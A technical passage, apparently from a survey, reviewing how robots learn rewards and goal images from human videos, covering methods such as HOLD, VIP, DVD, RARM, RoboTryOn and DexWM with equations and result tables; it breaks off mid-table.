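*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent use of the cycle-consistency loss. It uses the loss to prepare training data for a policy that watches one human video and then does the task, rather than as a reward. The method combines the loss with a form of dynamic time warping, which matches the frames of two videos as closely as possible without going backwards in time. For each moment of a robot recording, the alignment finds the corresponding frame of the human video and maps the frames that follow it back to the robot recording. The policy learns to predict what the robot's cameras will show at these moments, and to predict the actions from that.

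This alignment was off by an average of 0.6% of the task at hand-marked events, compared with 7.9% for matching by relative time. Chen and colleagues then used a real two-armed robot to measure how much the alignment contributes to success on new tasks.

| What the policy works from | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| The whole human video | 21% |
| A part of the video chosen by time | 29% |
| A part chosen by progress | 45% |
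| The same, with prediction targets also chosen by progress | 62% |

Using progress instead of time thus doubles the success rate. This is good evidence that cycle-consistency can relate a human hand to a real gripper, but it took 193,462 robot recordings and 5,847 human videos, each paired with robot recordings of the same task. The robot was always a pair of ARX arms with parallel grippers, and Chen and colleagues say that very different bodies remain untested.

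Work on rewards has mostly moved to large models that take an instruction and a video as input. One reason, according to *Yuheng* (2026), is that distances between embeddings have no fixed scale and become less reliable when the viewpoint, lighting or robot changes. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. On successful recordings, the model learns to predict the fraction of time elapsed. That fraction doesn't measure progress in a failed recording, so for failures the model only learns to predict which of two recordings shows the task done better. It also trains on successful videos that switch to playing backwards partway through, which teaches it that progress can fall over time.

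This is close to the remedy that worked on the sweeping task, and most of the comparisons come from the data without extra work. In experiments on real robots, policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. However, not every model of this type works well with an unfamiliar body. One simulated test in the benchmark *RoboValue* (2026) keeps the tasks the same but replaces the usual ARX arms with two UR5e arms. On one of the scores for this test, Robometer averages about 84 out of 100 over 13 tasks, while RoboReward, a similar model trained without comparisons between recordings, averages about 11.

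## Learning distances to a goal from human video

XIRL needs a new encoder for every task. Other methods train on large collections of human video that cover many activities, and try to learn one measure of distance that works with any goal image. The training signal is usually time. In a clip of someone closing a drawer, a frame one second before the end counts as closer to the goal than a frame three seconds before the end.

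People can appear in such a system's training videos, its goal image, or both. An encoder trained only on videos of people must process images of a robot that was not in its training data, but the goal image can still show that robot, so both images being compared contain the same body. If the goal image shows a person, every comparison is between a human hand and a robot gripper. A system that works with robot goal images may still fail with human ones.

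### Predicting the time between two frames

*Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2022) presents HOLD (Human Offline Learned Distances), a method that estimates $\delta(s,g)$, the number of time steps an expert would need to get from the scene in image $s$ to the scene in goal image $g$. The data come from Something-Something v2, a public collection of 220,847 clips, about 169,000 of them in its training set, in which people do things like moving a book or pushing a mouse across a desk. The clips last four seconds on average, and most come from handheld cameras.

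One version, HOLD-R, predicts the time directly. With $s_t^i$ for frame $t$ of clip $i$, training minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_t \sum_{\delta} \big( d(s_t^i,\, s_{t+\delta}^i) - \delta \big)^2 ,$$

so any later frame of a clip can serve as the goal for an earlier one. The other version, HOLD-C, learns an embedding with the one-camera form of the triplet loss and uses the ordinary distance between two embeddings.

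HOLD-R can represent distances that depend on direction, but HOLD-C can't. For example, standing a bottle up takes longer than knocking it over. HOLD-R's network receives the two images in order, so it can output a different distance for each direction. HOLD-C uses the distance between the two images' embeddings, which is the same both ways.

On unseen human clips, the time predictions from the version of HOLD-R used in the robot experiments were off by an average of 1.5 seconds, which is a lot for clips of about four seconds. It did better at putting frames in order, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would be perfect).

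### When the order of states carries over

A robot arm may need thirty seconds for something a person does in three, so times learned from people are wrong for the robot. The order can still be right. Alakuijala and colleagues point out that a reward based on $d$ can have the same best policy as one based on the true times, provided that actions have predictable results, $d(g,g)=0$, equal times give equal distances, and

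$$\delta(s,g) > \delta(s',g) \;\Rightarrow\; d(s,g) > d(s',g) .$$

The times themselves would carry over only if the human's and the robot's situations matched one to one, with every human action having a robot counterpart that leads to the corresponding state. Alakuijala and colleagues acknowledge that this may not fully hold. The order of states by distance to the goal carries over under a weaker condition. It stays the same if the robot is uniformly slower, but the same states must still be closer to the goal for both bodies.

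The table gives invented times for a person and two robots to put a book on a shelf. One robot's gripper can't pick up a book lying flat.

| Where the book is | Person | Slow arm | Arm that can't lift a flat book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in the middle of the table | 3 s | 30 s | 40 s |
| Sticking out over the far edge | 4 s | 40 s | 20 s |

The order of states from farthest to closest to the goal is the same for the slow arm as for the person. It is different for the other arm, which has to push the book out over the edge before it can grip it. A distance learned from people increases during that push, so the reward discourages the only method that works for this robot.

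### Faster learning on simulated arms

Alakuijala and colleagues turned the distance into a reward for reinforcement learning:

$$r_t = -\frac{\max\big(0,\; d(s_{t+1}, g) - d(g,g)\big)}{T} .$$

Subtracting $d(g,g)$ corrects for the positive time that HOLD-R may predict even when the two images are identical, since people in the clips often linger after finishing. The constant $T$ keeps the learned reward small enough not to outweigh a second reward from the simulator, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.

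This combination sped up learning considerably on the two harder tasks. The table shows how much practice the robot needed to reach the score where HOLD-C levelled off.

| Task | HOLD-C plus success reward | Success reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Push a puck | 80,000 steps | 800,000 steps |
| Open a drawer | 150,000 steps | Not reached in 2.75 million steps |

The speed-up was tenfold for the puck and at least eighteenfold for the drawer. For the drawer, the researchers also supplied an intermediate goal image with the gripper inserted in the handle, which may account for part of the gain. Three other tasks (closing a drawer, pushing a cup and turning a tap) were so easy that even a reward computed from the exact object positions sped up learning only slightly compared with the success reward.

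Without the success reward, HOLD solved the drawer-closing task but failed to push the puck. The robot quickly learned to put its arm where the goal image showed it and ignored the puck. With only the final goal image, the drawer-opening robot also got stuck matching the arm's position. Alakuijala and colleagues explain that the arm's position predicts elapsed time very well, so the learned distance can depend on it too heavily. A goal image showing a human hand would not even show the robot where to put its arm.

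The learned distance helped even with pushing a tap to the right, which none of the human clips show, and with pushing a puck towards the camera, which probably none of them show. But a network's scores on human clips did not predict how well a robot would learn from it, so developers can't pick the best network without testing the candidates on a robot.

### The robot's own goal image

HOLD takes its goal image from the robot's own view, which avoids the embodiment gap at test time. Its training would not prepare it for a goal image that shows a person, because neither the HOLD-R loss nor the HOLD-C loss relates one person to another or a person to a robot. Both frames in a HOLD-R training pair come from the same clip and show the same person in the same room, and each HOLD-C triplet also comes from a single clip.

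For comparison, Alakuijala and colleagues tested the reward that Sermanet and colleagues had used for pouring, in which the robot follows a human video frame by frame. They tried three videos per task from a set made to resemble the robot's scene. The robot still learned poorly, especially when pushing. They attribute this to slight differences in starting state, speed and cropping, and conclude that this kind of reward works only when all three are nearly identical.

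This is evidence against following a video on a fixed schedule. It is not evidence against time-contrastive embeddings, because HOLD-C uses one successfully. With a single goal image, the robot can start elsewhere, take a shortcut or finish sooner than the person did. The older reward also used pictures of people as goals, while HOLD used a picture of the robot, so the change of body may account for some of the difference. Giving HOLD the last frame of the human video as its goal would have tested this.

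### A smoother distance

Value-implicit pre-training (VIP) also learns from video of people and takes its goals from the robot. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained it on about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video. They assign a reward of −1 to each frame before the last one in a clip. The value of a frame is then minus the number of steps left, with distant steps counting for less.

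Learning such values normally requires knowing the person's actions, which a video doesn't record. Ma and colleagues rewrite the problem in an equivalent form from which the actions disappear. Let $D_t = \|E(o_t) - E(g)\|$ be the distance from frame $t$ to the last frame of a clip. In the form they give as code, the loss is

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[D_0] + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,1 + \gamma D_{t+1} - D_t}\big].$$

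The first term pulls the start of the clip towards its end. The second penalises a frame unless it is about one step further from the goal than the next frame. If $D_t = 1 + \gamma D_{t+1}$ holds throughout, a frame $k$ steps before the goal has distance $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.98$, this distance is 9.1 for 10 steps, 31.8 for 50 and 47.6 for 150.

The resulting distance falls more steadily as a task advances. In videos of a real robot, VIP's distance rose in 24% of steps, compared with 32% for R3M, an encoder trained on the same human videos with a time-contrastive loss and text descriptions. A planner can get stuck wherever the distance rises on the way to the goal. In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks and three cameras, a planner using VIP's distance succeeded about 30% of the time, and 44% when it tried more candidate actions. With the other encoders,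 trying more actions often made performance worse, because the planner found more ways to reduce the distance without doing the task. The planner tried its actions in the simulator itself, so errors in a learned world model did not affect these results.

On a real Franka arm, Ma and colleagues used the reward to decide which moments of about 20 demonstrations the robot should imitate most closely. The table shows success in ten trials per task.

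| Task | Plain imitation with VIP's encoder | Weighted by VIP's reward | Weighted by R3M's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% |

The goal for each task was the average embedding of the demonstrations' last frames, which came from the same robot and camera. Ma and colleagues say they tested VIP only with goals from the same domain. A goal from elsewhere, such as a photo from someone else's kitchen, could work badly because training tends to push images from different videos apart. The loss also includes frames from unrelated clips, and for these frames the second term shrinks as their distance from the goal grows.

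### A human video as the goal

A robot can use a human video as its goal if training includes comparisons between people and robots. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, did this with DVD, the Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator. DVD is a network that receives two videos and estimates the probability $R$ that they show the same task. If $d_i$ and $d_i'$ show one task and $d_j$ another, training increases

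$$\log R(d_i, d_i') + \log\big(1 - R(d_i, d_j)\big).$$

The human clips and their activity labels come from Something-Something v2, and a smaller set of labelled recordings shows the robot. Either video in a pair can show a person or the robot, so the network has to learn what a person closing a drawer has in common with a gripper closing one.

The robot plans with a video prediction model, using DVD's score for each predicted video in place of a latent distance.

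Chen and colleagues tested this on a real WidowX200 arm in a scene absent from the training data. The two tasks were closing a toy kitchen door and pushing a tissue box to the left, and a single human video specified the goal of each. The network had seen no robot recordings of the pushing task.

| Training videos | Close the door | Push the box left |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
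| Robot only | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Robot and 2 human tasks | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Human videos clearly help, but six human tasks may have done better than nine or twelve by chance, since each success rate comes from only 20 trials. The benefit was similar in simulation. On three new tasks, average success rose from 33% with robot videos alone to 55% when videos of nine human tasks were added.

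Chen and colleagues also gave the network trained only on robots a robot video as its goal, changing only the body shown. On the real arm, it succeeded in 5 of 20 trials on the door and 8 of 20 on the box, hardly different from the results with a human video. In simulation, its success rate was 27%, slightly lower than with a human one. The results changed little probably because the goal had little effect on this network's actions. Given human videos, it closed the drawer in 67% of trials and turned the tap in 1%, which suggests that the robot moved toward the same area whatever the video showed.

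DVD also loses much of the precision that makes a goal image useful. Its labels name types of action, such as "closing something", so videos of a cup going onto the top shelf and onto the bottom shelf could count as the same task. The score measures whether the robot is doing the right kind of task, but not whether the object ends up in exactly the right place.

The table compares these methods with the two earlier ones.

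| Method | Bodies in the training videos | What the goal shows |
|---|---|---|
| Time-contrastive network (pouring) | People and robots | A person, frame by frame |
| XIRL (pushing a puck) | People | People, averaged over final frames |
| HOLD | People | The robot's own scene |
| VIP | People | The robot's own scene |
| DVD | People and a robot | A person, as an example of a task |

### The trouble with time as a label

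In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) object to learning values from the time left in a human video. Suppose someone reaches for a microwave, stops for five seconds to answer a question, and then opens the door in two seconds. The pause adds five seconds to the label of every frame before it, so a frame from one second before the pause is labeled "8 seconds to go" instead of 3. Most human videos also end in success, so a network can learn to reward anything that looks like a typical attempt. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) adds that when the body or the scene changes, two states can look similar even though the task is complete in only one of them.

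A large test of recent reward models suggests that this is a real problem. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, labelled with what the robot had achieved at each moment. A common test of such models is how closely their scores follow elapsed time in successful runs. RoboReward's correlation was 0.81 and Robometer's 0.83, but RoboReward recognised only 4% of the moments when the robot lost progress, and Robometer 26%. A control that scores only by elapsed time gets a perfect correlation and recognises none of these moments.

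The best models were much better at judging finished runs. When choosing between attempts at the same task, they picked the most complete one at least three quarters of the time. These models take the goal as a written instruction rather than an image, so it doesn't show a human or robot body.

### Rewarding the object's motion

Verghese and Atkeson replace the time to the goal with the motion of objects. From human videos of a task, they train a network to predict where points on the relevant objects will move next. When the robot tries the task, a tracking program measures where those points actually go. With $\Delta p$ for a point's predicted movement and $\Delta q$ for its observed movement, the reward is

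$$r_t = \sum_{\text{points}} \max\left(\frac{\Delta p \cdot \Delta q}{\|\Delta p\|\,\|\Delta q\|},\; 0\right).$$

A point scores 1 for moving in exactly the predicted direction and 0 for moving sideways or backwards. The person's hesitation at the microwave now affects only the frames in which it happens. The hand and the gripper aren't among the tracked points, so the reward doesn't compare them directly. But the formula ignores distance, so a door that moves a millimetre in the right direction scores as high as one that swings wide open.

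A real robot started from ten demonstrations, and an hour of practice with this reward increased its success on a task by more than 30%. Across several simulated and real tasks, the resulting policies matched or outperformed earlier methods, including VIP. These experiments measured transfer from human training videos to a robot, but the user specifies the task in words, not with a picture of a person.

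*GenFlowRL* (2025) describes a similar reward but uses human demonstrations as its reference. It compares the flow of the object, meaning the paths of points on it, rather than whole images. The researchers recorded five human hand demonstrations for each of four tasks: picking and placing, pouring, pivoting and folding. A real xArm7 then carried out preset motions matched to those demonstrations, and the reward rose steadily as the robot progressed. This shows that the reward can relate a hand's work to a gripper's, but a reward that simply increased with time would also have risen steadily. The researchers did not train a policy with the reward in this test.

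### Matching a reference at any speed

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) solves the scheduling problem that Alakuijala and colleagues found in frame-by-frame imitation. It trains a network on ordinary videos, without needing robot data, to predict whether two five-frame clips show similar motion. Given one successful demonstration of a new task, the system compares the robot's latest clip with every clip in the demonstration. The position of the best match gives the robot's progress, so the robot can move faster, pause or recover from a mistake. The robot earns a reward of 1 only when the match is strong enough and later in the demonstration than any previous match.

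The strength requirement matters because failed attempts often resemble successful ones. RARM gave one failed attempt at folding clothes 50% of the total reward it gave a successful attempt. Under the same rule, VIP gave the failed attempt 82%, and RARM without the requirement gave it 189%. After 90 practice runs on a real two-armed robot, a policy trained with RARM folded clothes in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 9 for Robometer's reward and 7 for a reward given only on success.

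Yang and colleagues warn that RARM may work less well when the body or viewpoint changes a lot, and a phone video of a person would change both. Their calibration could make this worse, because they set the required match strength by comparing the demonstration with itself. For a human demonstration, this compares hands with hands, which would probably give higher scores than comparing a hand with a gripper. The system might then reject every match, and the robot would get no reward even for doing the task correctly.

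## Redrawing the goal for the robot's own camera and body

One can edit the goal image instead of training an encoder to ignore the hand in it. Software removes the hand, draws the robot in its place and gives the edited image to the encoder as if the robot's own camera had taken it.

Write $T$ for this redrawing step. With a goal photo $x_g$, the residual distance becomes

$$\min_{s \in R} \| E(I(s, c)) - E(T(x_g)) \|_1 .$$

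If the redrawn image $T(x_g)$ is exactly what the robot's camera would show in some reachable state, the residual distance is zero, even if the encoder is sensitive to every finger and camera angle. If the image shows a state outside the reachable set $R$, the planner still cannot match it. Redrawing therefore makes the generator, the program or network that draws the robot, responsible for ensuring that the goal is feasible, rather than the planner.

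### Two early systems

The first system changed the viewpoint but not the body. Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Imitation from Observation*, trained a network $M$ on pairs of videos that show the same task in different settings. From frame $t$ of video $i$ and only the first frame of video $j$, it has to predict frame $t$ of video $j$:

$$M(o_t^i,\, o_0^j) \approx o_t^j .$$

The first frame shows the camera angle and where the objects start, so a robot can take one picture of its own scene and get a prediction of how every later step should look from the same angle. The robot then trained with reinforcement learning, earning reward for keeping its camera images close to the average of the translated demonstrations.

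A real Sawyer arm learned to push, sweep and ladle from human videos. In the ladling task, it got an average of 66% of the almonds into the pan. But Liu and colleagues avoided the differences between the human and robot bodies by giving both the same tool and cropping the videos around the relevant area. They left large differences between bodies to future work.

Smith, Dhawan and colleagues (2019), in *AVID*, redrew the body, using human and robot pictures with a similar perspective. They used CycleGAN, a method for translating between two collections of images without matched pairs. One network, $G$, turns human pictures into robot pictures, and another, $F$, turns robot pictures into human ones. Two more networks try to tell the results from real pictures. A further loss penalises any picture that does not survive the round trip:

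$$\|x - F(G(x))\|_1 + \|y - G(F(y))\|_1 .$$

This assumes that human and robot pictures correspond one to one, which can only be roughly true because a hand has many poses that a two-finger gripper has no equivalent for.

A person picked the frames in which each stage of the task was complete, such as the cup standing in the coffee machine. CycleGAN redrew them, and a classifier for each stage learned to recognise the redrawn frames. The robot then planned in a latent space with the cross-entropy method, using the classifier's score where V-JEPA 2-AC uses a latent distance, so the redrawn frames served as goal images. The table shows success in ten trials per task on a real arm.

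| Method | Make coffee | Fetch a cup from a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| AVID | 80% | 70% |
| Imitating the whole redrawn video | 0% | 0% |
| Time-contrastive network, one camera | 0% | 0% |
| Imitating the robot's own demonstrations | 90% | 40% |

Some redrawn frames had obvious errors, including a gripper in the wrong place and a deformed cup. A few frames with such errors were still good enough to plan towards, but imitating entire redrawn videos failed. Smith and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the errors and partly to the lack of separate stages.

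### From a hand to a gripper, step by step

Newer systems redraw whole videos. *H2R-Grounder* (Ci, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns a video of a person into a video of a Franka arm.

1. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to the person in every frame.
2. A pose network finds the hand. The midpoint between the tips of the thumb and index finger stands in for the gripper's position, and the thumb's direction for its orientation.
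3. An inpainting model, which fills gaps in pictures with plausible content, removes the person. The objects still move as they did before.
4. The software draws a faint red dot at the gripper's position and a blue arrow for its orientation.
5. A video generator adds a robot arm that follows the dot and the arrow.

To train the generator, Ci and colleagues did the same to robot recordings from Droid. They removed the arm, marked where the gripper had been, and trained the network to restore the original video. The training doesn't need matched pairs of human and robot videos, because both kinds look much the same once reduced to a scene with a dot and an arrow.

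The last frame of such a video could serve as a goal image, and the whole video as training data. Ci and colleagues did not test either use on a robot. They had 22 people with computer science backgrounds compare H2R-Grounder's videos with those of three other video generators. Participants ranked H2R-Grounder first for physical plausibility in 63.6% of the rankings, compared with 18.2% for the best alternative. It takes about 13 seconds per frame on a data-centre graphics card, which is tolerable for a single goal image but slow for large amounts of training video.

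Automatic image-quality scores are a poor measure of whether the gripper is in the right place. When Ci and colleagues left out the dot and arrow, the arm often strayed from its path, but a standard measure of similarity to the real video (1 means identical) fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

An older approach draws the robot with ordinary computer graphics. In *Phantom*, Lepert, Fang and Bohg (2025) estimated the human hand's pose, removed the arm by inpainting and overlaid a rendered robot in the matching pose. They trained a policy on the edited videos alone and ran it on a real robot. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) gives similar renderings to a world model, which generates the robot's video.

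Rendering guarantees that the robot has the right shape, but generators can get it wrong. *Bridging the Embodiment Gap* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on videos of grasping and pouring. VACE, a general video editor, often drew a humanlike hand instead of the requested robot hand. Phantom rendered the correct robot hand, but it looked pasted on, with unrealistic lighting.

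### Keeping only the task or the motion

Li, Yang and colleagues built a system that describes a video with two codes, one for the task and one for the body. The task code comes from a written description, the hand's motion and the paths of the objects. The body code comes from a picture of the hand or gripper. In training, the system's generator learns to rebuild each video from that video's two codes, while extra loss terms reduce the information the codes share. To convert a human video, the system combines the video's task code with a robot's body code.

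This scored slightly better than VACE on video quality and clearly better than Phantom. In the only downstream test, which used a simulated humanoid, a policy trained on the generated videos had an error of 0.189 on unseen robot recordings, compared with 0.201 for an earlier method. Li and colleagues report no success rates. Their task code contains the hand's positions, rotations and grip, so it still describes how a human body did the task. Making the two codes statistically independent doesn't ensure that a robot can perform the same motion.

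TrajSkill, which Tang, Lou and colleagues (2025) present in *Trajectory Conditioned Cross-embodiment Skill Transfer*, discards much more. It reduces the human video to the paths of a few moving points. A standard program first estimates the motion $F_0(x,y)$ of every pixel in the first frame, and the system then samples points from a grid with probability

$$p(x,y) = \frac{\|F_0(x,y)\|}{\sum_{(x',y')} \|F_0(x',y')\|} .$$

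It follows these points through the video. A generator takes their paths, a written instruction and a first frame showing the robot, and produces a video of the robot doing the task. A policy then turns this video and the robot's current observations into actions.

These paths remove skin and fingers from the picture, and Tang and colleagues say that the paths eliminate the embodiment gap. But the sampling rule favours whatever moves first, usually the hand. A cup that is not yet moving has $F_0 = 0$ and almost no chance of selection, so the paths describe the hand's motion more than the cup's.

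On simulated robot tasks, TrajSkill's videos scored 39.6% better on a measure of realism than those of CogVideo, a general video generator. But CogVideo had to generate the motion without the paths. TrajSkill's policy succeeded in 44.7% of these tasks, compared with 38.3% for the best alternative.

The test with human videos was smaller. Using TrajSkill, a real Franka arm guided by videos of a hand picked up a banana in 90.9% of trials and put it in a basket in 81.8%. The rates for Diffusion Policy were 81.8% and 72.7%. These figures are all consistent with 11 trials per method, so TrajSkill's lead would be one trial on each measure.

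### Training robots on redrawn videos

The strongest evidence that redrawing helps robots comes from RoboTryOn, which Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*. The system first redraws frames in which the hands slow down. A video generator, guided by a skeleton of the hand, then fills in the motion between them. An inverse dynamics model, a network that infers actions from the frames before and after them, produces the joint commands. Finally, the system corrects the wrist positions using the reconstructed human hand.

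Lee and colleagues tested this on two robots, each with two arms and many-jointed hands. They had robot demonstrations for four pick-and-place tasks, but only human videos for seven others, such as pouring and brushing. The table shows average success on those seven, with 28 trials per task.

| Training data | OpenArm | RB-Y1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| With human videos, arm masked out (EgoMimic) | 5.1% | 5.1% |
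| With human videos, robot rendered on top (Masquerade) | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| With human videos redrawn by RoboTryOn | 73.0% | 46.9% |
| Redrawn videos only | 48.5% | 40.3% |

The gain is too large to be chance, but better pictures may not explain all of it. EgoMimic and Masquerade get their actions by retargeting, which converts one body's motion into motion for another. RoboTryOn instead infers most of its actions from the generated video, and its networks also trained on extra robot videos that the other methods did not use.

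Lee and colleagues tested the pictures separately by comparing embeddings of edited human videos with embeddings of real robot videos. The distance between the two collections was 125.5 for unedited human videos and 32.7 for redrawn ones. Rendering a robot on top roughly halved the unedited distance, and masking the arm hardly changed it. This is encouraging for planners that use latent distances, but the test compares whole collections of frames, while planning requires one particular goal to match one particular state.

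Much simpler editing can also help a policy. *EasyMimic* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) paints the hand in random colours so that the policy learns to ignore its appearance. With this and a few robot demonstrations, a low-cost arm scored 0.87 out of 1 on three tasks, compared with 0.40 without the recolouring. Recolouring would not fix a goal image for a planner with a frozen encoder, because the image would still show a hand.

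### Contacts and hidden surfaces

In a picture from a single camera, a gripper 2 cm in front of a mug can seem to be holding it. A planner given such a picture as its goal could match the image closely without grasping the mug.

Cheng, He and Zhu (2026), in *Robotizing Human Videos with Physically Consistent Interactions*, tried to prevent such errors in rendered videos. They estimate which parts of the hand touch the object, then reduce these to one point on the thumb and one on an opposing finger, which a two-finger gripper can imitate. To decide which parts of the gripper are visible, they compare its depth with that of the scene, and draw a gripper pixel only where

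$$D_{\text{scene}} \ge D_{\text{robot}} .$$

(*DexStitch* (2026) also uses estimated contacts to place the robot and to decide whether it or the object is in front.)

Cheng and colleagues trained policies on the same human videos with and without these corrections. The table gives average success on four simulated tasks with one of the two image encoders they tested.

| Training data | Usual scene | Scene with extra objects |
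|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 42.3% | 16.5% |
| With Masquerade's videos | 65.5% | 23.5% |
| With both corrections | 68.0% | 45.8% |
| With the depth correction only | 70.8% | 30.3% |
| With the contact correction only | 66.3% | 35.8% |

The corrections make little difference in the usual scene but nearly double the success rate when there are extra objects on the table. On a real arm, the corrected videos gave at most one more success in ten trials than Masquerade's. These results are only indirect evidence about contact, since nobody checked the estimated contact points against real ones. The edited videos only trained the image encoder, and all the actions came from robot demonstrations. A wrong contact could do more harm if a planner used it as its goal.

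Hidden surfaces are harder to reconstruct because the picture doesn't show them. If a hand covers a mug's handle, the inpainting model has to generate that side of the mug without seeing it. It might put the handle on the left when it was on the right, and a planner would then try to turn the mug around. The depth correction doesn't solve this, because Cheng and colleagues estimate the scene's depth from the inpainted picture, which includes the generated parts.

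None of these studies measured how often the invented parts were wrong. The closest result comes from Lee and colleagues. When they gave their video generator only the first redrawn frame, the objects and the scene deviated from the human video, and success on the seven new tasks fell from 73.0% to 39.3%. That drop measures the effect of errors that build up over a video, but a wrong guess about a hidden handle could be present from the first frame.

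### The camera is still in the wrong place

Most of the newer systems change the body but keep the viewpoint. H2R-Grounder and RoboTryOn put a robot into the original scene, so a redrawn phone photo of a kitchen still shows it from the phone's position. If that photo were used as a goal image, it would still not match the view from the robot's camera.

TrajSkill starts from a picture of the robot's scene, but it takes the points' paths from the human video as pixel positions. If the two cameras are positioned differently, the paths lead to the wrong places in the robot's view. The early system by Liu and colleagues is the only one here that learned to translate between viewpoints, and it needed demonstrations from several viewpoints for every task.

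Some systems also need calibration, meaning measurements of the camera's optics and its position relative to the robot. Phantom and Masquerade need it to render the robot at the right size and place, and EasyMimic needs it to convert hand positions into robot commands. H2R-Grounder needs it only for the robot recordings it trains on, so it can process videos from the internet. Ci and colleagues left the rendering methods out of their comparison because the test videos lacked calibration. They show a Phantom frame in which the gripper floats above a book even though the camera was calibrated, and they attribute the error to inaccurate depth. Nobody measured how quickly results worsen as calibration becomes less accurate.

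### Poses the robot cannot reach

Suppose a person puts a jar on a shelf 1 m away, and the robot's arm is 80 cm long. A video generator can draw a longer arm, since its training loss doesn't penalize wrong arm lengths or joint angles beyond the robot's limits. Rendering is safer because it normally starts with inverse kinematics, a calculation of the joint angles that would put the gripper in the required place, and this calculation has no exact solution for the jar. But even a pose with valid joint angles may require the elbow to pass through a cupboard, and a robot can't perform some human motions however well the software redraws them.

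Lee and colleagues came closest to measuring feasibility. They replayed the actions from 66 redrawn videos of pick-and-place tasks in simulated copies of the scenes, without letting the robot correct itself. The replay completed the task in 69.7% of cases, compared with 34.8% for actions retargeted directly from the human hand. Most of the difference arose during grasping. The remaining failures could have come from unreachable poses, but also from errors in the inferred actions or the simulated copy.

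RoboTryOn's advantage in grasping probably comes from its training on robot videos. The hand skeleton gives the generator only rough guidance, and the details of the grasp come from the robot hands in those videos. This makes a feasible grasp more likely, but the generator could also replace an unusual grasp with a more common one. If the person deliberately held a knife by the handle, a generator trained mostly on videos of robots grasping objects around the middle might draw a goal that the robot can reach but the user doesn't want.

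AVID used human feedback to correct such mistakes. Whenever a classifier judged that the robot had completed a stage, a person confirmed or rejected this with a key press. The system added the robot's camera image to the goals after each success and to the counterexamples after each failure. During practice, the goals came to include real images of states the robot had reached, so they depended less on CycleGAN's generated images. Each task took fewer than 150 key presses and about an hour of training, which is reasonable for a task the robot will repeat but too much for a goal photo it will use once.

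## World models that share objects but keep bodies apart

Redrawing a goal image puts a different body into the picture, but the planner still compares one whole image with another. A world model can instead represent the hand and the objects separately. The planning cost then has a term for each,

$$C = w_o\, d_{\text{object}} + w_h\, d_{\text{hand}} ,$$

and the designers can decide how much the hand should count. If the goal shows a person's hand around a cup, a gripper may be able to bring $d_{\text{object}}$ to zero, while $d_{\text{hand}}$ always stays above it.

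Several recent world models move in this direction after training on recordings of people. Most of them still take goals that show the robot.

### A hand term next to the latent distance

*World Models Can Leverage Human Videos for Dexterous Manipulation* (Goswami, Bar and colleagues, 2025) presents DexWM, a world model for multi-fingered robot hands. Large collections of recordings from such hands don't exist, so DexWM learned from 829 hours of EgoDex, which contains videos of people handling objects while wearing headsets, and about 100 hours of Droid.

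A frozen image encoder, DINOv2, turns each frame into 448 patches with 1,024 numbers each. The predictor takes the embeddings of recent frames and an action, and outputs the next embedding. An action has to mean the same thing for a person and a robot, so it describes how 21 points on each hand move through space, along with any movement of the camera. A robot's joint angles determine where its points are. The match between bodies is partly improvised. The Allegro hand used in the tests has four fingers, so the researchers reused its last finger as the little finger. Droid's gripper has no hand-like fingers, so they placed invented points in circles around its tip.

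Training minimises

$$L = \|\hat s - s\|^2 + 100\,\|\hat V - V\|^2 ,$$

with both terms averaged over their entries. The first compares the predicted embedding $\hat s$ with the actual one. The second is the hand consistency loss. A small network reads 12 heatmaps $\hat V$ from the predicted embedding, each of which should be bright where one fingertip or wrist is. Hands cover only a small part of the image, so without this loss a prediction can put them in the wrong place at little cost. Adding it raised the share of keypoints that landed within 20 pixels of their true position, four seconds ahead, from 26% to 60%.

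The planning cost has the same structure:

$$C = \|\hat s_T - s_g\|_2 + 0.001\, d_{\text{keypoints}} .$$

The second term is the pixel distance between the keypoints the network finds in the predicted embedding and those it finds in the goal embedding. Goswami and colleagues write that planning worked better with both terms than with the latent distance alone. They give no success rates for this comparison, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

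Prediction tests of DexWM show why a hand term might help. These compared DexWM with a version of the earlier model PEVA that received the upper-body pose but no finger movements. For predictions four seconds ahead, PEVA's embeddings were closer to the truth than DexWM's (an error of 0.62 against 0.67), but it placed fewer keypoints correctly (56% against 60%). The differences are small, but they mean an embedding can be closer to the goal overall while the hand is further from where it should be, and a planner that minimises only the latent distance would select that outcome.

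Before testing, the researchers fine-tuned DexWM on about four hours of exploratory movement by a simulated Franka arm with an Allegro hand. These recordings contained no successful grasps. The table shows how often DexWM succeeded in 50 simulated trials per task and in 12 grasp attempts with a real arm.

| Method | Reach | Grasp | Place | Grasp, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
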